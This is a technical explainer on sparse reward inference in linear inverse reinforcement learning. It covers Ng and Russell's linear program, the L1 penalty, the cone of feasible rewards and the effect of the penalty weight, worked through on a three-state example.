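# L1 penalties and sparse feature selection in linear inverse reinforcement learning

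## Why observed behaviour fits many rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the agent's behaviour, to work out what the agent is trying to achieve. This is useful partly because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. For a self-driving car, as Jordan Alexander points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), the designer would have to list every behaviour that matters and decide how much each one counts. Recordings of skilled people are often easier to get. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers inferred an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from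 recorded flights, then used them to train a helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed three algorithms for the problem and called its main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The reward that is zero everywhere belongs to that set because it makes every action equally good. Some remedies favour rewards that are non-zero in few places, either by penalising the size of the reward (the L1 norm, defined further on) or by building the reward from a few features. Whether this finds the right reward depends on what the set contains, and for a small world we can write the set down exactly.

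### States, policies and values

Most work on the inverse problem models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

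The value function of a policy gives, for each starting state, the expected discounted sum of the rewards that an agent collects by following the policy from there:

V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], where s₀ = s.

A policy is optimal if no other policy achieves a higher value from any state.

In the inverse problem, the learner knows everything except the reward R. The demonstrator is the agent that produced the behaviour, and the intended reward is the one it actually pursues. Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state. Vaidyanath, reviewing their paper in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this makes the mathematics simpler. With N states, the reward is then a vector R of N numbers, one per state, called a reward table.

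A small example shows most of what can go wrong. States 1, 2 and 3 lie in a line. The agent can move right or left, and a move off either end leaves it where it is. The demonstrator always moves right, so it ends up in state 3 and stays there. The discount factor is 0.5.

### The optimality condition

Suppose the demonstrator takes the same action, a₁, in every state. This loses no generality because we can relabel the actions in each state, as Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025). Let P₁ be the matrix whose row i holds the transition probabilities from state i under a₁, and let Pₐ be the corresponding matrix for another action a.

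The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Written for all states at once, with I for the identity matrix:

V = R + γP₁V, so (I − γP₁)V = R, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

The inverse of I − γP₁ exists whenever γ is below 1. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) expand it as the series I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + … in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The entry in row i and column j of the inverse is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an agent that starts in state i. The value of state i is therefore the sum, over all states j, of this entry times the reward in state j.

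The other ingredient is Bellman's optimality principle. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the agent could not gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards is worth

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′. The term R(s) is the same for every action, because the reward depends only on the state, so it drops out of the comparison. So does the factor γ, provided it is positive. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university slides, sets out these lines of the proof and arrives at P₁V ≥ PₐV, entry by entry. Putting in the expression for V gives the condition on the reward itself:

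(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁.

This condition is necessary and sufficient, and with N states and k actions it amounts to N(k − 1) linear inequalities in the N unknown rewards. The margin at a state is the smallest of its k − 1 left-hand sides, which is how much better the observed action is than the best alternative, leaving out the common factor γ. Ng and Russell's linear program is designed to find a reward with large margins and a small L1 norm.

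In the three-state example the values are easy to find without inverting anything. An agent in state 3 collects R₃ for ever, which is worth R₃(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2R₃. Working backwards,

- V₃ = 2R₃
- V₂ = R₂ + 0.5V₃ = R₂ + R₃
- V₁ = R₁ + 0.5V₂ = R₁ + 0.5R₂ + 0.5R₃

Moving left is the only alternative, so each state has one inequality. From state 1, right leads to 2 and left leads back to 1. From state 2 the choice is between 3 and 1, and from state 3 between 3 and 2. The margins are therefore

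- state 1: V₂ − V₁ = −R₁ + 0.5R₂ + 0.5R₃
- state 2: V₃ − V₁ = −R₁ − 0.5R₂ + 1.5R₃
- state 3: V₃ − V₂ = R₃ − R₂

and the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal when none of them is negative. The margin at state 2 is the sum of the other two, so its inequality adds nothing. What is left reads quite simply: state 3 is at least as good as state 2, and state 1 is no better than the average of states 2 and 3.

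A great many rewards pass.

| Reward (R₁, R₂, R₃) | Margins at states 1, 2, 3 | What the demonstrator would be after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | reaching state 3 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | getting out of state 1 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 1.5, 2.5, 1 | going as far right as possible |
| (0, −1, 2) | 0.5, 3.5, 3 | reaching state 3 in spite of a cost at state 2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | nothing in particular |
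| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | nothing at all |

The observed behaviour excludes some rewards. The reward (0, 1, 0), which would have the agent stop in the middle, has margins 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and fails because two of them are negative. For a reward that passes, a margin of zero means that two actions are tied. Under (−1, 0, 0), an agent in state 3 loses nothing by stepping left to state 2 and coming back, so always moving right is optimal but not the only optimal policy. When every inequality is strict, the observed policy is the only optimal one, as *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves for finite-horizon problems.

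These differences matter once somebody uses the reward in a changed environment. If state 3 is closed off, so that a move right from state 2 leads nowhere, an agent with the reward (0, 1, 2) goes to state 2 and stays, while an agent with (0, −1, 2) keeps to state 1. Arora and Doshi give this kind of transfer as a main attraction of inverse reinforcement learning, since a reward can remain valid after a change in the environment that makes the old policy useless. That advantage depends on the learner picking the right reward, and the demonstration supports both of these rewards equally.

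### The solutions form a cone

The feasible set is the set of all rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. Arora and Doshi attribute the ambiguity in the reward to the learner's input, which is usually a small number of recorded trajectories. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) makes the stronger point that even exact knowledge of the demonstrator's policy does not identify the reward, so more data cannot narrow the feasible set to a single reward. The three-state example assumes the policy is known exactly.

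Each inequality has the form "coefficients times R is at least zero", so each cuts reward space along a plane through the origin and keeps one side. The feasible set is the intersection of these half-spaces, which is a convex cone. It therefore contains every positive multiple of any reward in it, and the sum of any two. For example, the rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1000) and (0, 0, 0.001) explain the behaviour equally well. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) finds that the feasible set is also a convex cone when states and actions are continuous and the unknown is a cost instead of a reward.

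The zero reward is at the tip of every such cone. Every cone also contains the constant rewards, which Zhu and colleagues list as trivial solutions. Adding the same number c to every entry of R raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does, so comparisons between actions don't change. In the example, (−1, −1, 0) is (0, 0, 1) with 1 subtracted from each entry, and it has the same three margins. Arora and Doshi conclude that the entry-by-entry distance between an inferred reward and the intended one is a poor measure of success, because rescaling a reward or adding a constant changes its entries without changing behaviour.

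For the three-state line one can picture the whole feasible set. It is a wedge. Its edge is the line of constant rewards, and its two faces are the planes on which the margins at state 1 and state 3 vanish. Those planes happen to meet at a right angle, so the wedge fills exactly a quarter of reward space. Every reward in it has the form

(c − p + q/2, c, c + q), with p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0,

where p is the margin at state 1, q is the margin at state 3 and c is any number whatever. Watching the demonstrator for ever would reveal the signs of p and q. It would reveal nothing about their size, and nothing at all about c.

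Komanduru and Honorio describe the same geometry using the coefficients of the inequalities. Each inequality contributes one point, here (−1, 0.5, 0.5), (−1, −0.5, 1.5) and (0, −1, 1), and a reward fits if all the points lie on one side of the plane perpendicular to it. They sort problems by where the origin lies relative to the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the points. If the origin lies outside the hull, some reward makes the observed policy strictly better than every alternative. The three-state line is an example, since the reward (0, 0, 1) gives three positive margins. If the origin lies on the boundary, non-zero rewards fit but always leave at least one tie. If it lies in the interior, they conclude that no non-zero reward fits.

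That last case cannot arise for rewards that depend on the state alone. Adding a constant to every state's reward doesn't change the inequalities, so the coefficients of each one sum to zero. All the points therefore lie in one plane through the origin, and their hull has no interior. At worst, constant rewards are the only solutions. Suppose there are two states and two actions, stay and switch, and the demonstrator always stays. Its behaviour in state 1 requires R₁ ≥ R₂, and its behaviour in state 2 requires R₂ ≥ R₁, so only constant rewards satisfy both. A learner that excludes constant rewards correctly returns no solution in this example.

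*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the same cone without value functions. It uses a policy's occupancy measure, which is the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. A reward fits if its total under the demonstrator's occupancy measure is at least as high as under any other policy's, and the rewards that fit form the normal cone at the demonstrator's occupancy measure. In the example, an agent that starts in state 1 and always moves right visits the three states 1, 0.5 and 0.5 times after discounting. An agent that always moves left visits them 2, 0 and 0 times. Subtracting the second set of visits from the first gives (−1, 0.5, 0.5), the coefficients of the margin at state 1.

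Even more rewards fit the same behaviour when the reward can also depend on the action. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contrasts Ng and Russell's inequalities, which test a given reward, with a recipe by Metelli and colleagues that generates every feasible one. In the discounted case, the recipe assigns any number V(s) to each state and gives each state-action pair the reward V(s) minus the discounted expected V of the next state. It then subtracts any non-negative amount from the rewards of actions that the demonstrator does not take. On the three-state line, the three values V(s) can vary without affecting any comparison between actions, whereas in the state-only table only the constant c can.

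### Measuring the size of a reward

To choose from the cone a learner needs some ranking of its members, and sparsity methods rank them by size or by the number of non-zero entries. Four measures recur. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The squared L2 norm is the sum of their squares, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. The count of non-zeros is the number of entries that differ from zero; the set of those entries is the support of the reward. (Some authors call the count the L0 norm, although it is not strictly a norm, because doubling a vector does not double it.)

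The measures give conflicting results even for rewards that cannot be distinguished by observing any behaviour. The three rewards in the next table differ only by an added constant, so each has margins of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.

| Measure | (0, 0, 1) | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) | (−1/2, −1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of non-zeros | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| L1 norm | 1 | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| Squared L2 norm | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
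| L-infinity norm | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Of all the constant shifts of (0, 0, 1), the reward itself has the fewest nonzero entries and the smallest L1 norm. The squared L2 norm is smallest for the middle column and the L-infinity norm for the last, both of which spread the reward over every state. Cutting an entry from 0.1 to 0 lowers the L1 norm by 0.1 but the squared L2 norm by only 0.01, so a squared penalty does little to push small entries to exactly zero. It is also lower for several modest entries than for one large entry with the same total size.

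Minimising the number of nonzero entries would target sparsity directly, but it is hard to compute because the count jumps when an entry reaches zero, and a direct search has to consider 2ᴺ possible supports for N states. The L1 norm is convex, and a linear program can minimise it. In *Feature Selection Using Regularization in Approximate Linear Programs for Markov Decision Processes*, Petrik, Taylor and colleagues (2010) give the same two reasons for using the L1 norm in approximate linear programming: it encourages sparse solutions, and it keeps the program linear, whereas the L2 norm would make it quadratic.

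The L1 norm is still only a stand-in for sparsity. The reward (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) fits the demonstration and has an L1 norm of 0.6, less than the 1 of (0, 0, 1), although none of its entries is zero. Minimising the L1 norm favours small vectors as well as sparse ones, and because the solutions form a cone, any of them can be scaled down to lower its norm without making it sparser.

### Three objects that can be sparse

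"Sparse" can describe a reward table, a list of feature weights or a value function, and a claim about one rarely applies to the others.

In Ng and Russell's method for finite state spaces, the L1 penalty encourages a sparse reward table, meaning one that is zero in most states. For large state spaces, they use a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists given features of the state and w lists their weights. In Alexander's example, a feature is a car's average speed. If the weights are sparse, only a few features affect the reward. The two kinds of sparsity are the same only if each feature marks one state.

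Suppose the features on the three-state line are the position (1, 2, 3), a constant (1, 1, 1) and a marker for the middle state (0, 1, 0). A weight of 1 on position alone gives the reward table (1, 2, 3), which explains the demonstrator's behaviour and has no zeros. The one-entry table (0, 0, 1) needs all three features, with weights 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A penalty on the table and a penalty on the weights would therefore push a learner towards different rewards, and the choice of features affects which rewards count as simple under a penalty on the weights.

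Most L1 work in ordinary reinforcement learning concerns the value function. The algorithm observes rewards but must estimate long-run values over a state space too large to tabulate. Petrik and colleagues write the value function as a weighted sum of many features and limit the L1 norm of the weights to avoid overfitting when samples are limited. They exempt the constant feature from the limit, partly because a constant shift does not affect the policy. In *Greedy Algorithms for Sparse Reinforcement Learning*, Painter-Wakefield and Parr (2012) drop the L1 norm, add features one at a time, and compare the results with L1 methods.

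Sparse rewards do not generally give sparse values, because value spreads backwards from a rewarding state to every state that leads to it. On the three-state line, the reward (0, 0, 1) gives the values (0.5, 1, 2). Sparse values can also come from a less sparse reward. The values (0, 0, 1), for example, come from the reward (0, −0.5, 0.5), which has two non-zero entries and also fits the demonstration. Painter-Wakefield and Parr construct a five-state chain with rewards of 1 in three consecutive states, 0 in the last, and a negative reward in the first that exactly cancels the value of the later rewards, so four rewards are non-zero but only three values are. One of their greedy algorithms, which picks whichever feature correlates best with the remaining error, starts with the first state, even though its value is zero.

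Painter-Wakefield and Parr also prove that if m features suffice to write the value function exactly, then m features suffice for the reward, once each feature is replaced by itself minus its discounted expected value at the next state. They use this result to prove that another of their algorithms recovers a sparse value function, under a condition on the feature list. That algorithm takes the reward vector as input, but in the inverse problem the reward vector is unknown and the learner has only the inequalities.

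## The linear program of Ng and Russell

Ng and Russell's response to degeneracy was to rank the rewards in the feasible set by their margins and L1 norm, and to find the best one with a linear program. (In a linear program, the objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Solvers handle such problems quickly even with thousands of unknowns.) For a world with N states the problem is

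maximise Σᵢ minₐ [(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

subject to (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁,

and |Rᵢ| ≤ Rmax for every state i.

Here Pₐ(i) is row i of the matrix Pₐ, the minimum runs over the actions other than a₁, and ‖R‖₁ is the L1 norm of the reward table. The expression in square brackets compares the observed action with one alternative, so its minimum is the margin at state i. The user chooses the penalty weight λ and the reward bound Rmax.

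On the three-state line the three margins add up to −2R₁ − R₂ + 3R₃. With Rmax set to 1, the problem is to maximise

−2R₁ − R₂ + 3R₃ − λ(|R₁| + |R₂| + |R₃|)

over tables in the feasible set whose entries all lie between −1 and 1.

### The sum of margins

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell wanted a reward that "maximally differentiates the observed policy from other, sub-optimal policies". Without the margin term, the objective would be just −λ‖R‖₁, which the zero reward maximises. If λ were also zero, every feasible reward would score the same.

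The margin compares the observed action only with the best alternative. A lecture from Brown University (2024) presents a variant that sums the differences from all the alternatives, which makes the objective already linear but changes what counts as a good reward. If the agent on the three-state line can also stay put, then under the reward (−1, 0, 0), moving right from state 2 beats moving left by 1 but only ties with staying. Ng and Russell's margin at state 2 is therefore 0, while the variant's sum is 1.

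The optimality condition is necessary even when the total margin is large, because a sum can be high when one of its terms is negative. Suppose that in the two-state world from the previous section, where the demonstrator always stays, an attempt to leave state 2 now succeeds only one time in four. With γ = 0.5, the reward (1, −1) gives the states values of 2 and −2. The margin is 4 at state 1 and −1 at state 2, for a total of 3. This is the best reward within the bound by total margin alone, but under it the demonstrator should try to leave state 2. The optimality condition rules it out and leaves only the constant rewards, whose total margin is 0.

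This strictness is a problem when the demonstrator pursues several subgoals in turn. Zhu and colleagues point out that such a demonstrator may follow a policy that no single reward explains, in which case the program tends to return the zero reward.

The program favours large margins, which is an assumption because the behaviour does not reveal how large the margins are. IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this preference as a secondary objective, added because the behaviour does not determine a unique reward, and notes that different studies choose different secondary objectives.

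### The bound on the reward

Without the bound, the problem usually has no solution. Doubling any reward in the cone doubles its margins and its L1 norm, and therefore the objective. So if any feasible reward scores above zero, scaling it up increases the objective without limit. On the three-state line with λ = 0, for example, the reward (0, 0, 1) scores 3 and (0, 0, 1000) scores 3,000.

Cevher's *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* includes the bound in the problem statement, where the learner cannot observe the rewards but knows that they lie between −Rmax and Rmax. In practice the learner rarely knows such a bound, but the choice of Rmax matters little. Changing it from 1 to 100 multiplies the solution by 100 and leaves its zeros in the same places, which is why Zhu and colleagues tell users to pick any positive number.

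The shape of the bound matters more than its size because it limits each entry separately, so raising the reward in one state doesn't tighten the limit on any other. With λ = 0 on the three-state line, the best table is (−1, −1, 1), with margins of 1, 3 and 2. Both R₂ and R₃ reach the limit, even though lowering R₂ by one unit adds only 1 to the total margin and raising R₃ by one unit adds 3.

Zhu and colleagues also allow a one-sided bound, from 0 to Rmax, when the rewards are known to be nonnegative. On the line, this changes the unpenalised answer to (0, 0, 1). The table becomes sparse without an L1 penalty because zero is now the lowest value an entry can take.

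### The L1 penalty

The L1 norm favours small rewards as well as sparse ones. Arora and Doshi mention only the preference for small values, as does *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey of methods that infer objectives from decisions. The Gradient mentions both effects and compares the penalty to regularisation in supervised learning, where penalising large parameters discourages needlessly complicated models.

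In this program, the L1 penalty matters more for making the reward sparse than for shrinking it. In ordinary regression, an L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients it keeps. Here it cannot shrink the reward as a whole, because any reward table with a positive score and no entry at the bound could be scaled up to score higher. The best table therefore has at least one entry at ±Rmax, unless the best score is zero. The penalty can still affect which entries are nonzero.

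Suppose λ = 2.5 on the three-state line. One unit of reward in state 3 adds 3 to the total margin and incurs a penalty of 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. One unit of negative reward adds only 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, both less than the penalty, so those entries should be zero. The solution is therefore (0, 0, 1), whereas without the penalty it is (−1, −1, 1).

The table (−1, −1, 1) is (0, 0, 2) with 1 subtracted from each entry, so the two tables rank all policies identically, even in a changed environment. At this value of λ, the penalty has made the table easier to read without changing the preferences it describes. Other values of λ can also change the preferences.

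### Conversion to a linear program

The objective above contains minimums and absolute values, so it is not linear. But it is concave, as maximisation requires, and two standard substitutions make it linear.

Introduce a new variable mᵢ for the margin at each state and another, uᵢ, for the absolute value of each reward. The problem becomes

maximise Σᵢ mᵢ − λ Σᵢ uᵢ

subject to, for every state i and every action a other than a₁,

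- mᵢ ≤ (P₁(i) − Pₐ(i))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R
- 0 ≤ (P₁(i) − Pₐ(i))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R
- −uᵢ ≤ Rᵢ ≤ uᵢ
- −Rmax ≤ Rᵢ ≤ Rmax

Each mᵢ must be no greater than any of the differences at state i. The objective increases with mᵢ, so at the optimum mᵢ equals the smallest difference, which is the margin. Each uᵢ must be at least as large as both Rᵢ and −Rᵢ. When λ is positive, the objective falls as uᵢ grows, so at the optimum uᵢ equals |Rᵢ|. On the line with the extra action of staying put, state 2 has the constraints m₂ ≤ V₃ − V₁ and m₂ ≤ V₃ − V₂, and we don't need to know in advance which difference is smaller.

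The substitution works because the program penalises the L1 norm. If the objective instead increased with the norm, uᵢ would grow without limit rather than settle at |Rᵢ|.

With N states and k actions, this gives 3N variables and 2Nk + 2N inequalities. A 5×5 grid with four actions needs 75 variables and 250 inequalities, which is small for a linear program. Zhu and colleagues replace only the minimum by hand and leave the L1 norm to CVXPY, a Python package that accepts it directly, so their version has 2N variables and 2Nk inequalities. They say they wanted to make the method usable by people with no background in convex optimisation, since the original paper did not describe a solver.

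### Corners and exact zeros

The constraints of a linear program define a region with flat sides, and if there is a best point, there is one at a corner. Through any point that is not a corner, there is a line along which one can move a little in both directions without leaving the region. A linear objective either stays constant along that line or rises in one direction, so one can move along it without lowering the objective until another constraint is reached. Repeating this leads to a corner at least as good as the starting point.

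For the reward table itself, a corner is a point where N independent conditions from the following list hold:

- an entry is exactly zero
- an entry is at Rmax or −Rmax
- a margin is exactly zero
- two alternative actions tie for next-best in some state

If a solution has no ties of the last two kinds, every entry must therefore be −Rmax, 0 or Rmax, as in both solutions found above. Each such tie allows at most one entry to take another value.

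Zero is on the list because of the L1 penalty. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so moving an entry away from zero raises the penalty by λ per unit, however small the move. If the gain in total margin is less than λ per unit, the entry stays at exactly zero. A squared penalty has no kink at zero. On the three-state line, replacing the L1 term with 1.5 times the squared L2 norm gives the table (−2/3, −1/3, 1), which has no zeros.

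A corner solution is not necessarily sparse. With λ = 0, nothing specifically pushes entries to zero, and the optimal corner in the line example is (−1, −1, 1), which has no zeros. When several reward tables tie for best, the simplex method still returns a corner because it moves from corner to corner, but an interior-point method can return a mixture of the tied corners with fewer zeros than any one of them.

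### Tests on grids

Ng and Russell tested the tabular program on a 5×5 grid. The true reward map, which The Gradient reproduces from their paper, has a reward in only one square, and the maps recovered by the program become simpler as λ increases. This case favours an L1 penalty because a non-zero reward cannot be sparser than one square. The test shows that the program can pick out a sparse reward, but not how often a real demonstrator's reward is sparse.

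Zhu and colleagues ran the same program on a larger 16×16 grid, where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. Each chosen action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. With λ = 2 and Rmax = 100, the program took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means that the two tables are proportional and a random table would score about 0. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the demonstrator's in 94% of states.

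One might expect a figure higher than 94%, because the constraints require the demonstrator's action to be optimal in every state. In about 15 of the 256 states, the recovered reward probably makes another action equally good, and the planner happened to choose that one. Small numerical errors in the solver could have the same effect. Satisfying the optimality condition therefore doesn't ensure that an agent trained on the reward will copy the demonstrator.

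The cosine similarity is harder to interpret because it changes when a constant is added to a reward, though not when the reward is scaled. The tables (0, 0, 1) and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) differ only by a constant, but their cosine similarity is 0.82. A score of 0.85 could therefore reflect a real difference in preferences or a harmless shift.

### Linear rewards over large state spaces

A reward table needs one number per state, which is impossible when the state is a continuous quantity such as position or speed. Ng and Russell's second algorithm instead solves for the weights w of a linear reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) summarises their argument that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient because the features can be non-linear.

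The method works because values are linear in the weights. Let Vⱼ(s) be the value of following the demonstrator's policy from state s if feature j were the whole reward. Then

V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) + … + w_d V_d(s)

for d features. The learner can compute the functions Vⱼ once, before it knows any of the weights. Each comparison between the observed action and an alternative is then a linear expression in w.

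An infinite state space has infinitely many optimality constraints, so the algorithm imposes them only at a finite sample of states. The observed policy also may not be optimal under any combination of the given features, so the algorithm allows violations but counts them double. If the observed action is better than an alternative by x, the objective counts x when x is positive and 2x when x is negative. The program stays linear because this is the smaller of x and 2x, and each minimum needs only one more set of inequalities. A limit on the size of each weight replaces Rmax.

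The relaxed program counts violations double, which discourages them but does not rule them out. In the two-state world where leaving state 2 rarely succeeds, suppose the features are one marker for each state and the weights are limited to between −1 and 1. The weights (1, −1) again give margins of 4 and −1. The violation now counts as −2, so the score is 2, while a constant reward scores 0. The relaxed program therefore returns the reward that the tabular program excludes. In this example, the penalty would have to be at least four times the violation to remove this reward's advantage over a constant one. A user of the relaxed program needs to check whether the observed policy is optimal for the returned reward.

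Ng and Russell tested this algorithm on the mountain car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach the top of a hill. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, and the car can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. They divided the states into a grid of 120 by 120 cells to model the dynamics. The reward was a weighted sum of 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped functions of position, and the linear program used a sample of 5,000 states.

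The choice of features accounts for much of the result. All 26 functions ignore velocity, so the program could not return a reward for driving fast, whatever the demonstration. In the usual version of the task, the car loses one point per time step until it reaches the goal. That reward depends only on position, so the features suit it, although smooth bumps can only approximate the jump at the goal. Excluding velocity was a form of feature selection, but the experimenters did it in advance rather than leaving it to the linear program.

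### Learning from sampled trajectories

Both algorithms so far require the learner to know what the demonstrator would do in every state, but usually it has only recordings of the demonstrator. Ng and Russell's third algorithm keeps the linear reward but compares whole policies from a starting state s₀, instead of single actions in each state.

For this it needs the feature expectations of each policy, meaning the expected discounted sum of each feature along the policy's behaviour. The learner estimates them by averaging over recorded or simulated trajectories. The value of a policy from s₀ is then the weighted sum of its feature expectations. As The Gradient describes it, the algorithm starts with random weights and one random policy and repeats the following steps:

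1. Estimate the value of the demonstrator's policy and of every policy generated so far, as functions of the weights.
2. Solve a linear program for the weights that make the demonstrator's policy look best compared with the generated ones.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the resulting reward, and add it to the list.

Step 3 finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current weights. If that policy earns more than the demonstrator does, adding it to the next linear program favors different weights. The procedure stops after a large number of rounds. It requires a way to run its own policies but not the demonstrator's full policy, and every round solves a complete reinforcement learning problem. The lecture from Brown University calls the algorithm an important first step but not very practical or efficient.

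For one round on the three-state line, suppose that the agent starts in state 1, each state has one marker feature, and the first generated policy always moves left. With marker features, the feature expectations are the discounted visit counts from the previous section, (1, 0.5, 0.5) for the demonstrator and (2, 0, 0) for the generated policy. The linear program maximises the difference in value between the two policies, −w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.5w₃, with each weight between −1 and 1. The solution is (−1, 1, 1), and the demonstrator's policy is optimal for it. Subtracting 1 from each entry gives (−2, 0, 0), so this reward describes an agent that only wants to leave state 1. If step 3 returns the demonstrator's policy, which ties for best, further rounds add no information and the weights stay the same.

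The tabular program can also use recordings directly. Zhu and colleagues keep the reward table and its L1 penalty, but they split a recording into stretches, each with its own goal, and impose the constraints only at the states visited in that stretch. They tested this on a 48×48 grid where a "greedy snake" chases a reward that jumps to a random square whenever the snake reaches it. The recording had 2,022 actions and 48 changes of reward location. In every stretch, the square with the highest inferred reward was the true location, and the inferred rewards predicted 94% of the actions. Solving all the linear programs took 432 milliseconds in total. However, the researchers supplied the times when the reward moved, which a real recording would not include.

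### Where the L1 penalty applies

The L1 penalty in the 2000 paper applies to the reward table, not to the feature weights, so it does not select features. The Brown University lecture lists the L1 term among the details of the tabular program, and for continuous states lists a bound on the norm of the weights instead. The Gradient's account of the trajectory algorithm has no L1 term either. The algorithm for large state spaces does have a penalty, but it applies to violated optimality constraints, not to the size of the weights.

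On these accounts, Ng and Russell's L1 term selects states. Someone who supplies 26 features to the algorithm for large state spaces should expect a reward that uses most or all of them.

This happens because the bound lets each of the d weights lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the permitted region is a box. At every corner, all the weights are 1 or −1, as with the weights (−1, 1, 1) in the last example. Limiting the sum of the absolute weights instead would give a region whose corners lie on the axes, where only one weight is non-zero. With that sum limited to 1, the best weights in the same example are (−1, 0, 0).

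## How the penalty weight changes the answer

In Ng and Russell's linear program, a unit of reward must add at least λ, the penalty weight, to the total margin to be worth including. On the three-state line with Rmax = 1, the total margin is −2R₁ − R₂ + 3R₃, so the program's answer changes at λ = 1, 2 and 3.

| λ | Reward returned | Total margin | L1 norm | Score | Same preferences as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
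| below 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 6 − 3λ | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 5 | 2 | 5 − 2λ | (0, 1, 2) |
| 2 to 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 − λ | (0, 0, 1) |
| above 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no preferences |

Each unit of positive reward in state 3 adds 3 to the total margin, while each unit of negative reward adds 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. An entry stays nonzero as long as each unit adds more than λ, so as λ rises, the entry for state 2 drops to zero first, then state 1, then state 3. The program can treat the entries separately because the agent has only one alternative action, which makes the total margin linear, and because all the resulting tables satisfy the optimality condition.

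At each switch, the two neighbouring tables and every table between them tie for the best score. For example, when λ = 1, every table (−1, x, 1) with x between −1 and 0 scores 3, and a solver may return any of them.

The last column changes less regularly than the others. As the previous section showed, (−1, −1, 1) describes an agent that cares only about reaching state 3. Adding 1 to each entry of (−1, 0, 1) gives (0, 1, 2), which describes an agent that wants to be as far right as possible. So as λ rises, the inferred goal changes from the first to the second and back again, while the table steadily loses entries. If state 3 is closed off, only the second goal still gives the agent a reason to prefer state 2. A table with fewer entries therefore doesn't necessarily describe simpler preferences.

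The L1 norm of the answer never rises as λ increases. Each reward table's score equals the table's total margin when λ is zero and falls linearly as λ grows, at a rate equal to the table's L1 norm. The program selects the table with the highest score, and as λ grows, tables with smaller L1 norms overtake those with larger ones. This argument does not apply to the number of non-zero entries.

### Why the answer jumps to zero

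Doubling a reward table doubles its score, so any feasible table with a positive score can be improved by scaling it up until some entry reaches the bound. If no feasible table has a positive score, the best score is zero, which the all-zero table achieves. Rewards of intermediate size can be optimal only at the critical penalty weight, where they tie with the all-zero table.

This is unlike lasso regression, the best-known use of an L1 penalty, which fits coefficients to data by minimising the squared prediction error (here, half the sum of squared differences) plus λ times the L1 norm. Suppose a lasso estimates three coefficients whose measured values are −2, −1 and 3, the same numbers that multiply the rewards on the line. It moves each coefficient towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. The last column of the next table shows the linear program with a squared L2 penalty instead of the L1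 penalty.

| λ | Linear program, L1 penalty | Lasso | Linear margins, squared L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1.5, −0.5, 2.5) | (−1, −1, 1) |
| 1.5 | (−1, 0, 1) | (−0.5, 0, 1.5) | (−0.67, −0.33, 1) |
| 2.5 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.5) | (−0.4, −0.2, 0.6) |
| 3.5 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.29, −0.14, 0.43) |

The lasso's coefficients reach zero at the same values of λ as the linear program's rewards, but they shrink gradually. Just before λ reaches 3, the last lasso coefficient is close to zero, while the linear program still gives state 3 the full reward of 1. This difference arises because the lasso fits data that have a scale, so its squared error is smallest for coefficients of a particular size. The demonstrator's behaviour doesn't set a scale for the rewards, so the linear program takes its scale from Rmax.

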